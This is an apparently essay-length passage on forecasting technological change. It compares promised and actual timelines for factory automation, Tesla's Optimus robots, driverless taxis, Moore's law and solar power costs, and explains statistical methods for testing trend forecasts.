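The more automated plants did better under both kinds of management, so Smith was right to think that robots could save labour. But an automated mass-production plant needed 36% more hours per car than an equally automated lean one. The survey compared different plants at one time, and very few were both lean and lightly automated, so we cannot use it to work out exactly what a given plant would gain by changing. Its results are consistent with what happened at Hamtramck, where productivity rose 65% between 1986 and 1991 as managers removed equipment and involved workers more.

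### Tesla's Model 3

NUMMI closed in 2010, and the electric carmaker Tesla bought its Fremont factory. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, wanted to build the Model 3 there on a line too fast for people to work on. Tesla announced both the targets and the results.

| Target | When Tesla set it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 cars in July to September 2017 | August 2017 | 260 |
| 5,000 a week by the end of 2017 | August 2017 | 793 in the last seven working days |
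| 2,500 a week by the end of March 2018 | January 2018 | 2,020 in the last seven days |
| 5,000 a week by the end of June 2018 | January 2018 | 5,031 in the last week |

Tesla took eleven months to reach a rate it had expected to reach in five, a slip of six months and a slip ratio of 2.2. It reached that rate with a special effort in the last week of June, but averaged only about 4,100 cars a week over the next three months.

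In April 2018 Musk wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake", that the mistake was his, and that "humans are underrated". Tesla had already torn out a complicated network of conveyor belts that did not work. Musk later told investors about a robot that kept failing to place fibreglass mats on top of battery packs. Tesla's engineers tested the car without the mats, found that it was no noisier, and dropped both the mats and the robot. In June the company put up a large tent beside the factory and assembled cars there with much less automation. About a fifth of the 5,031 Model 3s that Tesla built in the last week of June came from the tent.

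Musk was months late, whereas GM spent most of a decade on its programme. One likely reason is that Tesla could not survive long without selling the Model 3, so it had to find out quickly which machines worked.

### Humanoid robots

A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a person, so it could in principle use the same aisles, shelves and tools as human workers. It appeals to manufacturers mainly because they would not have to redesign the factory. In effect, its makers hope to avoid the rebuilding that delayed the gains from electric motors.

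Tesla has made the largest promises, for its Optimus robot, and Electrek (2026) traces how they changed. In June 2024 Musk expected 1,000 to 2,000 of the robots to be working in Tesla's factories in 2025. By January 2025 Tesla planned to build about 10,000 that year, and Musk was confident that several thousand would be doing useful things by year's end. New Market Pitch's *Tesla Optimus Deployment Tracker* (2026) estimates that Tesla actually built hundreds. On Tesla's January 2026 earnings call, Musk said that Optimus had done some basic factory tasks but was still in research and development, and that the robots in the factories were mainly there to learn.

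Tesla's production of Optimus robots grew in 2026, reaching several hundred a week by September, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*. But the robots' hands broke, suppliers could not keep up, and the software did not carry over well from one task to another. In October Tesla began building the robots on production lines at Fremont, in space it had used to assemble cars. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Tesla lance la production du robot Optimus* (2026), Musk is aiming for 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, though he warned of a slow start with setbacks. If "several hundred" in September meant 300, output would have to double about every two and a half months to reach 20,000 by then. Tesla's own quarterly update set no target for output (EconoTimes, *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target*, 2026).

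Musk now expects customers to receive their first robots in late 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, lists hands, durability and AI as the remaining obstacles. According to Hale (2026), in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, Musk again predicted in December that useful robots would arrive at scale in the last quarter of 2027, but he didn't say how many. If he is right, a milestone he said in January 2025 was eleven months away will have taken nearly three years, a slip ratio of about 3.

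The number of humanoid robots at work is hard to establish. Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility* (2026) notes that Tesla has never published a production count, and that widely repeated claims, such as 50,000 Optimus robots built or 10,000 robots deployed by its rival Figure, do not come from the companies. It finds real industrial use at only a few named sites.

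The best-known deployment of humanoid robots is at BMW's factory in South Carolina, where Figure's robots placed sheet-metal parts for welding. Figure says they ran for more than 1,250 hours, on a line that made 30,000 cars. One person working 40 hours a week would reach 1,250 hours in about 31 weeks. Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, carries plastic boxes between carts and conveyors in a warehouse in Georgia. Both jobs consist of moving similar objects between fixed places. The companies supplied the data themselves, and robots can run for many hours without being cheaper than the people they replace.

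### Factories with hardly any workers

A few factories have run almost without people for many years, using ordinary robot arms and machine tools. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to make robots since about 2001. Early press reports said its factory made about 50 robots a day and could run unattended for up to a month. In 2012 *The New York Times* visited a Philips shaver factory at Drachten in the Netherlands, where 128 robot arms worked alongside several dozen people per shift. That was about a tenth as many people as worked at a Philips factory in China that made shavers largely by hand.

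These plants make large numbers of small, rigid products whose designs change slowly, so engineers can fix the position of every part in advance and spread the cost over millions of units. Final assembly of a car is much harder to automate, because it involves soft trim, loose wiring and many combinations of options. Even a factory with nobody on the production floor needs people to maintain the machines, plan the work and design the next product.

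Workerless factories were therefore possible by the early 2000s, but they have not become widespread. Someone looking only at Fanuc would have concluded more than twenty years ago that the forecast had come true, even though GM's experience made it look unrealistic.

### Are big transitions always slow?

In an essay for Roots of Progress (2024), Jason Crawford argues from this kind of history that AI will take decades to transform the economy. His main example is steam. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, to pump water out of mines. Factories did not widely use steam engines until more than fifty years later, steamships and trains came about a century after Newcomen's engine, and farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years after it. For a while railways increased the number of horses, because horses carried goods to and from the stations.

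Steam power spread slowly, largely because the early engines were bad. Newcomen's engines pushed up and down and could not turn a wheel smoothly. They burned so much coal that they were profitable mainly at coal mines, and they were far too heavy to move. Engineers worked on these faults for generations, but steam engines never became light enough for most farms, which had to wait for petrol tractors. By 1900 the electric motor had fewer such problems, and most of the remaining delay came from the factories around it.

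AI could improve quickly but still be slow to change how companies work. In October 2024 Crawford listed limitations that AI still had to overcome, including limited memory and planning and unfinished work on using tools such as web browsers. Two years later, AI systems routinely browse the web and carry out long computer tasks, so those technical limits have eased much faster than steam's did. This progress is only weak evidence of how fast companies will reorganise. Crawford notes that each great transition has been faster than the last, and his guess that the AI transition will take decades is already far below the centuries that industry took.

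A common reply is that software needs no new buildings. A company can send a better model to all its customers overnight, and they can use it on computers they already own. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted AI that could join a company like a remote employee, reading its messages, using its programs and taking on whole projects. Fitting today's weaker systems into a business takes tedious work, but he thought such an AI would make much of that work unnecessary, so firms might adopt it quite suddenly.

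Firms have replaced some office technology quickly. In the mid-1980s, personal computers displaced dedicated word-processing machines within a few years, as David (2000) recounts in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*. Firms had to change little else because typists could keep producing the same letters and contracts at the same desks.

But the personal computer is also the best counterexample to the reply. It too needed no new buildings, and David reports that owning one could cost a business about ten times its purchase price, partly because staff had to learn to use it. Some companies seemed to earn surprisingly high returns on computers, but most of the extra return disappeared when economists also counted what those companies had spent on skilled staff, training and reorganisation. American output per hour grew by only 0.83% a year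 between 1988 and 1996, more than two percentage points below the rate of the 1950s and 1960s. Growth sped up from the mid-1990s, roughly 25 years after the first microprocessor, which was a long wait but shorter than for electricity. It slowed again about a decade later.

An existing firm may find it harder to reorganise its information than its buildings. Factories wear out, so the owner eventually has to build another and can choose a better layout. David observed in his 1990 paper that a company's records and procedures do not wear out, so nothing forces the company to redesign them. An insurer could give every claims handler an AI assistant and still require three signatures on each claim. The handlers would write their reports faster, but customers would wait almost as long for their money, much as the Taftville looms ran no differently when a motor replaced the engine.

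Aschenbrenner's remote employee would avoid some of this, because it could work within the old procedures as a new recruit does. The insurer would still have to decide what the AI may see and approve, and who is responsible for its mistakes. The insurer could make those decisions in months if it had a strong reason to, as Tesla did in 2018. New firms can skip the old procedures. Similarly, David found that the best electric factories appeared first in growing industries, where companies were putting up new buildings anyway.

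AI may also shorten the time firms need to learn how to use it. Electrification was delayed while architects and engineers worked out new factory designs one site at a time. AI systems could help firms redesign their work and share what succeeded much faster. Physical work still requires someone to build the equipment, though, and a robot whose hands keep breaking will delay production however good its software is.

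## Driverless cars

Between 2015 and 2019, carmakers and technology companies promised large numbers of driverless cars by about 2020, and nearly all of them missed their dates. The delay came mostly from the difficulty of making the cars safe enough. Driverless cars run on existing roads, so cities don't need to be rebuilt for them.

### What the companies promised

In December 2015, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have "complete autonomy in approximately two years". *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (Korosec, 2015) reported that he meant a car that could drive itself on any road, in any conditions, with a lower chance of an accident than a human driver. He expected regulators to take another year to approve it, and five or more years in some places. Fifteen months earlier, he had predicted that the technology would take five or six years.

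In October 2016, Elon Musk set a goal of showing a Tesla driving itself from Los Angeles to Times Square by the end of 2017, Inverse reported. Tesla missed that date. In April 2019, he told investors that Tesla would "for sure" have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year, according to Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*. He was counting on a software update to cars that customers already owned.

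Google was more cautious. In its *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project* (2015), Urmson said he wanted his 11-year-old son not to need a driving licence in four and a half years. Korosec reported that Google hoped to commercialise its technology by 2020. The project became a separate company, Waymo, which announced in March 2018 that it would add up to 20,000 electric Jaguars to its fleet, enough for about a million trips a day. Jaguar Land Rover (2018) promised to build the cars in the first two years of production, and Fortune (2018) reported that they would start carrying passengers in 2020.

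In an August 2016 press release that Electrek reprinted, Ford promised a "high-volume, fully autonomous vehicle for ride sharing in 2021". Ford's *Looking Further* specified that the vehicle would have no steering wheel or pedals and would stay within set areas. In November 2017, GM told investors that it would launch robotaxi fleets in several dense cities in 2019, according to Insurance Journal's *GM Plans Fleets of Autonomous Robo-Taxis by 2019* (2017). GM's president qualified the plan with "If we continue on our current rate of change".

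The ride-hailing company Lyft made the most ambitious predictions. Its co-founder John Zimmer wrote in September 2016 that driverless cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years. Engadget's *Lyft expects self-driving cars to handle most rides in 5 years* (2016) reported that he also expected private car ownership to end in large cities by 2025.

The table counts years in the same way as the one for Moon and Mars missions.

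| Promise | Made | Due | Reached | Slip (years) | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla: drives itself anywhere, more safely than a person | 2015 | 2017 | No | At least 9 | At least 5.5 |
| Google: technology on the market | 2015 | 2020 | 2020 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Ford: high-volume robotaxi without a steering wheel | 2016 | 2021 | No | At least 5 | At least 2.0 |
| Lyft: most rides driverless | 2016 | 2021 | No | At least 5 | At least 2.0 |
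| Lyft: private car ownership ends in large cities | 2016 | 2025 | No | At least 1 | At least 1.1 |
| GM: large fleets in several dense cities | 2017 | 2019 | No | At least 7 | At least 4.5 |
| Waymo: 20,000 Jaguars, a million trips a day | 2018 | 2022 | No | At least 4 | At least 2.0 |
| Tesla: a million robotaxis | 2019 | 2020 | No | At least 6 | At least 7.0 |

Google succeeded on a small scale in October 2020, when Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in some suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. Ford closed its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022, and GM gave up on robotaxis in 2024, so neither is likely ever to keep its promise.

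Rodney Brooks has tracked twenty such promises by executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) counts none of them as kept.

### Why good demonstrations misled people

In autumn 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through ordinary traffic in Austin, Texas, in a Google car with no test driver and no police escort. Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016) calls it the first fully driverless ride on public roads. Waymo did not open a service in Austin until 2025.

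Musk knew that a demonstration proved little. In the same interview in which he promised full autonomy in two years, he told Korosec, "Demoware is easy; production software is hard." He was dismissing a hacker who had built a self-driving car in his garage in about a month, and whose 2,000 lines of code could not cover the world's billions of odd situations.

Most driving is easy, so a short ride seldom includes a difficult situation. But a car may meet things on the road that it has never encountered before, such as a bicycle built for six people, an example from the US transport department's Volpe Center's account of a talk by Urmson. A car that makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles will complete a ten-mile demonstration without one 99.9% of the time. American drivers injure someone only about once every 1.3 million miles, so if one in ten of the car's mistakes hurts somebody,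 it will injure people 13 times as often as a human driver. Researchers often rate AI systems by the tasks they complete 50% or 80% of the time, but that level of reliability would be far too low for a taxi.

Deaths are rarer still, which makes it very hard to prove that a car is safe. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, a rate *F* of 0.0000000109 per mile. A car exactly that dangerous would cover *n* miles without a death with probability

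(1 − *F*)^*n*, which is very nearly e^(−*F* × *n*)

To be 95% confident that a car is no more dangerous than this, testers must drive until such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring by luck. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

*n* = −ln 0.05 ÷ *F* = 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Google's cars had driven themselves about 1.3 million miles by then, in six years of testing. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles required if nobody dies. By the same method, one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers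 do.

No company could therefore have shown by 2020, from test driving alone, that its cars killed fewer people than human drivers did. Companies had to start carrying passengers before they had this proof. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggested that an early release might save more lives overall, because the cars would improve faster. It also warned that public anger over a crash could stop the whole industry.

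### Cruise closes and Waymo grows

The warning proved roughly right for Cruise, GM's driverless taxi company. Cruise was the first to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major city, San Francisco. Its cars drove more than 5 million miles without a driver. In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian, and a Cruise car then dragged her along the road. Cruise was not fully open about the incident. GM suspended the service and then shut it down in December 2024. In a statement quoted by S&P Global, GM blamed the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market.

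Waymo, the main competitor, expanded one city at a time. It served Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles at the start of 2025 and added Austin and Atlanta that year. By November 2026 it had 13 operating areas according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), or 15 according to another report that month.

Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, up from about 100,000 in August 2024. The number has therefore doubled about once a year. Half a million a week is about 71,000 a day, or 7% of the million a day that Waymo described in 2018. If rides keep doubling every year, Waymo will reach a million a day in late 2030, eight years late and with a slip ratio of 3.

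Fortune also reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have. At the national average, people driving 270 million miles would injure about 210 others, so a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. They would kill only about three, which is too few to support a firm conclusion about deaths.

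The choice of comparison also matters, because Waymo has driven mostly on city streets in places with little snow. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded nonprofit, reached a similar conclusion in a separate study. But its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* points out that companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate only if a company publishes its miles, as Waymo does.

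Averages also do not show that the cars in a driverless fleet, unlike human drivers, can all fail in the same way at once, because they run much the same software. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from staff. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came faster than the staff could answer them. Cars stood still and blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service.

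Driverless cars have had more trouble on freeways. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless service there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and that a widely shared video showed one trying to get past police who were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents. It then paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them, for the second time that year, but continued on city streets. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that by 30 November Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet.

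### Where Tesla stands

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each. In October, Musk predicted 500 cars in the city by the end of December. A month later, he talked about doubling the fleet to roughly 60.

Progress was faster in 2026. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported that Tesla's cars in Austin appeared to be running without supervisors in August. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reported that Tesla's total of unsupervised miles rose from 380,000 in late July to over a million by 3 September. For one week in October, Tesla's cars drove further in Austin than Waymo's did, but Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reported that Waymo was driving seven times as many miles a week nationally. Tesla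 had 34 cars in Houston that month.

On 2 December, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had surpassed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not specify whether this included miles with a supervisor. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-door car with no steering wheel or pedals, carries passengers in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla plans to start in Miami on 10 December.

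In 2015, Musk described a car that an owner could send anywhere, and none of the developments above match that description. Tesla may deliver some Cybercabs to private buyers by the end of 2026, but Dow (2026) reports in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that the buyers will not be able to use them.

### Scoring a sceptic

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published his own dated predictions, most of them in the form "not before" a certain year. Many readers at the time thought him very pessimistic.

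| Brooks's prediction | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis with fixed stops in a major US city | Not before 2021 | Correct, unless Waymo's 2020 service near Phoenix counts |
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | Not before 2025 | Correct |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Almost certainly correct |
| Taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in their area | Not before 2032 | About eight years too slow, if remote help is allowed |
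| A major city reserves a district for driverless cars | Not before 2027, but by 2031 | First date almost certainly correct, second in doubt |

This is a much better record than the executives', but it was easier to achieve. A "not before" prediction fails only if the technology comes early, so a sceptic can score well by naming distant years. The one prediction in the table with a latest date looks likely to fail because Brooks was too optimistic. Brooks writes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that no city, except perhaps Singapore, has given the idea any thought.

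Whether Brooks's clearest error counts as one depends on what "driverless" means. He admits that by 2024 Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted would arrive no earlier than 2032, but he withholds full credit because of its remote staff. A commenter in calvinfo's thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard* called this "rules lawyering" and pointed out that Waymo reported roughly 10,000 miles per disengagement in California in 2024. But a disengagement means that the car gave up driving itself or a test driver took over, while remote staff usually only advise a car that is still driving itself. Companies do not publish how often remote staff give such advice. Brooks repeats a belief that it happens every few miles.

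He relaxed his definition only for the 50-city prediction, which he was going to win anyway. For him to lose, Waymo would have to go from about 13 areas to 50 in a single year. The relaxed definition would make his 2032 prediction wrong by eight years, setting aside his complaint that Waymo still doesn't always drop him at his door.

A newer prediction by Brooks may also prove too pessimistic. In March 2025 he said that Waymo and Amazon's Zoox would decide whether driverless cars succeed in the United States, and that "No one else matters". Tesla's service was still small in December 2026 but growing fast.

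### A failed forecast or a late one?

The Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (January 2024) described sceptics as "ultimately validated" when the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. That order applied to Cruise, but Waymo kept operating, and within three years it was giving at least five times as many rides as in mid-2024.

People who count driverless cars as a failed forecast can still point to what the companies promised. Brooks recalls that a self-driving car originally meant a family car that needed no driver and no remote help. Nobody sells one that works everywhere, and Lyft's prediction about car ownership was wrong. The driverless miles in Waymo's analysis took years to accumulate and equal about 0.009% of the about 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year.

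People who call the technology late use a different milestone, a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat that anyone in a large city can book. In 2017, GM expected to offer this in several dense cities in 2019. Waymo was offering it in San Francisco and Los Angeles by the end of 2024. The industry as a whole therefore took seven years to do what GM had forecast would take two, a slip ratio of 3.5.

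The first milestone is the better test of the claims investors and the public had heard, and the second is the better test of whether the technology works. Judged by the second, the sceptics of 2024 gave up on the technology just before it began to spread. An investor who believed GM in 2017 was right that robotaxis would come to big cities, but GM had closed Cruise by the time they were common there.

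## Computer chips and solar panels

Robotaxis arrived years late, but computer chips kept improving roughly on schedule for half a century, and solar panels became cheap far sooner than official projections suggested. People who trust exponential trends rely heavily on these two cases.

### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse* quotes his view that "certainly over the short term this rate can be expected to continue". He projected the trend ten years ahead, from about 64 components to about 65,000. In 1975 he revised his estimate of the doubling time to two years.

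The slower rate has held. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors (tiny electronic switches) in 1971, and Nvidia's Blackwell processor had 208 billion in 2024. That is about 26 doublings in 53 years, or one every two years. Many people quote 18 months, which fits computing speed better than transistor counts. Over 53 years, doubling every 18 months would produce about 450 times as many transistors as doubling every two years.

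The trend lasted partly because smaller transistors switched faster, used less power, and cost less, since manufacturers could fit more of them on each slice of silicon. Cheaper chips attracted new buyers, whose money paid for the next generation of factories. From the 1990s the industry also published shared roadmaps, so equipment makers knew what chipmakers would need and when. Moore's law had become partly a plan, and firms that fell behind it expected to lose customers to competitors that kept up.

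One part of the trend, the growth in clock speed, slowed sharply around 2005. Clock speed is the number of steps a processor takes per second. In Intel's desktop processors it rose from 33 million in 1990 to 3.8 billion in late 2004, doubling about every two years. Engineers had kept the chips from overheating by lowering the voltage as they shrank the transistors. By about 2005, the transistors were leaking so much current that engineers could no longer lower the voltage much. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors ran at about 6 billion steps per second, less than twice the 2004 speed. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip, which helps only when programmers can split the work into parts that run in parallel.

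Sustaining the growth in transistor counts also took far more effort. *Technology Feels Like It's Accelerating*, an article from the Washington think tank ITIF, cites a calculation by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb that doubling a chip's density now requires more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This implies that research effort grew by about 7% a year for four decades. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, a workforce of the early 1970s size would now need about 36 years for a doubling that the industry achieves in two. Anyone extending the trend was therefore also assuming that companies would keep spending more on research.

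### Solar power and its forecasters

A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost 82 cents. Installations grew as dramatically as the price fell, but the best-known official projections repeatedly showed them levelling off.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes these projections in its yearly World Energy Outlook. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares successive editions with actual installations. Each year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected that installations would stay at about that level. The main scenario in the 2018 edition projected that installations would fall to 90 gigawatts (GW) a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).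 In 2025 the world installed about seven times that much.

The IEA can reply that its main scenario follows governments' stated policies and is not a forecast, and governments did later adopt stronger policies. But pv magazine reports that a study of every IEA outlook from 1993 to 2022 found the projections of total energy demand largely accurate and those for solar far too low.

Cost projections were no better. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) examined 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of installing solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and every projection was below 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, that is a total fall of 80%, compared with 23% at the average projected rate and less than 46% in even the most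 optimistic projection. At the average projected rate, an 80% fall would have taken about 62 years instead of ten. This gives a slip ratio of 0.16, which is proportionally as large an error as taking six times as long as projected.

Part of this error came from limits the modellers had imposed. Many of them used Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, but added a minimum cost and a limit on how fast countries could install panels. They did this because the models otherwise switched to solar implausibly fast. Way and colleagues point out that such limits always make the results more pessimistic, and that real costs have repeatedly fallen below the supposed minimums.

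### Solar in 2026

Some recent forecasts have been too high. In August 2026 the research firm BloombergNEF expected the world to install 649 GW of solar that year. By 30 November it had cut its forecast for the third time that year, to 556 GW, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026). Øvrebø (2026) reports in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* that the IEA expects 547 GW, down from 634 GW in 2025, which would be the first fall in over a decade.

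Most of the fall is in China, where BloombergNEF expects 37% fewer installations. New rules there make solar producers sell at market prices, which are far lower than what they used to receive. Several other large markets also have more midday solar power than their grids can use. Annual growth in installations had already slowed from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026), which uses a slightly higher industry count.

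The IEA expects 632 GW of new solar installations in 2030, almost exactly the 2025 figure. The agency has wrongly projected flat installations many times before, but this time BloombergNEF's forecast of 658 GW is close to the IEA's, and the slowdown is already visible. Even flat installations would add a lot of capacity. Touriño Jacobo (2026) writes in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* that the agency forecasts 3.6 terawatts of new solar between 2026 and 2031, which is more than the world had installed in total by early 2026.

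The fall in costs has paused too. Large solar plants produced electricity at an average of $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025, the same as the year before and 89% less than in 2010, according to TaiyangNews' *IRENA*. Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026), in *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, expect costs to fall more slowly until 2035 because the technology is maturing.

Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, are more optimistic. They find that the cost of solar modules (the panels themselves) and the other costs of building a solar plant have both fallen by about 12% a year, and they forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour by 2050. But they calculate that solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036 if they kept growing at recent rates, so growth has to slow before then. If costs depend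 on production, as Wright's law assumes, the 2050 forecast rises to between $12 and $15.

### How researchers test trend forecasts

Researchers usually test trend forecasts by hindcasting. They choose a past year, fit a trend using only earlier data, and compare its predictions with what happened next. Repeating this for many years and technologies shows how far off such forecasts typically are.

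In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six formulas for predicting the cost of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with between 10 and 39 years of data for each. One formula was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, and a third used only annual production. The rest were variations or combinations of these.

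Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. One formula combining the two fitted past data well but predicted so badly that the researchers left it out of the final comparison. The two simple laws performed similarly because production of nearly every technology had grown exponentially. If production doubles every three years and costs fall by a fixed percentage with each doubling, they also fall by that percentage every three years. The laws would give different forecasts if production stopped growing exponentially, as may now be happening with solar. The data contained too few such cases to show which law would do better.

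Nagy and colleagues also forecast that household solar power would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, with an error range of about a factor of two either way for 2020 and a factor of five for 2030. They estimated that power from large plants costs about two-thirds as much, which implies about 1.3 cents in 2030. Power from large plants still cost 4.4 cents in 2025, so the central forecast now looks too optimistic, though the actual 2030 cost will probably be within the error range.

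J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for how large such errors should be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

*y* next year = *y* this year + *μ* + *n*

The drift, *μ*, is the average yearly change, which is negative when the technology gets cheaper. The shock, *n*, is random, with a standard deviation of *K*. Shocks accumulate, so if a shortage of silicon raises the cost this year, every later year starts from a higher level.

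A forecaster who has *m* years of past changes takes their average as the drift and extends it for *τ* years. The shocks during those years add *K*² × *τ* to the variance of the error. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with a variance of *K*²/*m*. Because the forecaster multiplies this mistake by *τ*, it adds *K*² × *τ*²/*m*. Together:

variance of the error = *K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each using only the five most recent yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as expected. The fit was good once they allowed part of each year's shock to carry over into the next. They chose the size of this carry-over to match the errors, so the good fit is not entirely independent evidence. Longer records improved the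 forecasts, which suggests that the underlying trends were fairly stable.

### A worked forecast

Solar modules cost $0.82 a watt in 2013. From 33 years of changes, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a *K* of 0.15. The forecast for 2023 is then:

central forecast = 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 10) = $0.30

variance = 0.15² × (10 + 10²/33) = 0.0225 × 13.03 = 0.293

standard deviation = √0.293 = 0.54

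A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the central forecast on the logarithmic scale. This is equivalent to dividing and multiplying the forecast by about 2.9, which gives a range of $0.10 to $0.87 a watt. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the cost of modules in 2023 at $260 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars, or roughly $0.23 a watt in 2013 dollars. That is about a fifth below the central forecast and well within the range.

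The forecast was good but imprecise. The top of its range is above the 2013 price, and allowing for shocks that carry over widens the range to between $0.07 and $1.26.

The length of the record also matters. With five years of data instead of 33, the bracket in the variance grows from 13 to 30, and the simple range widens to between $0.06 and $1.51. Once a forecast extends further ahead than the record goes back, most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the trend. This is a serious problem for young trends, including those in AI.

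### Smil and Gordon

In *Moore's Curse*, the energy scholar Vaclav Smil argues that chips have led people to expect too much of everything else. He says people expected hypersonic aircraft, individually tailored cancer cures and printed hearts because they were used to the pace of electronics. But most of what modern life depends on, such as food, steel and transport, improves by about 1.5 to 3% a year.

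The table converts his rates into the time each technology takes to become twice as good. The rates for costs come from Farmer and Lafond.

| Measure | Years to improve twofold |
|---|---|
| Cost of hard disk storage | 1.2 |
| Cost of a transistor | 1.4 |
| Cost of solar modules | 7 |
| Cost of PVC plastic | 10 |
| Cost of Danish wind turbines | 17 |
| Fuel economy of new US cars | 28 |
| US maize yield | 35 |
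| Energy needed to make steel | 40 |

Smil is right that chips are a poor guide to how fast other things improve. Some improvements also stop. Intercontinental travel went from about 35 kilometres an hour by ocean liner in 1900 to 885 by jet in 1958, and has barely sped up since. However, he mostly measured physical performance, which has natural limits, while the trend studies measured cost. Cost can keep falling for longer because manufacturers can find cheaper ways to make much the same product. Nagy and colleagues found that many ordinary products also improve exponentially, though more slowly than electronics.

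Scientific American's *Despite What You Might Think, Major Technological Changes Are Coming More Slowly* summarises the economist Robert Gordon's argument that the main technologies of modern life, including sanitation, electricity, motorways and air travel, were in place by 1970. He argues that computing has since been the only notable exception to a general slowdown, and that daily life in rich countries looked much the same in 2019 as in 1979.

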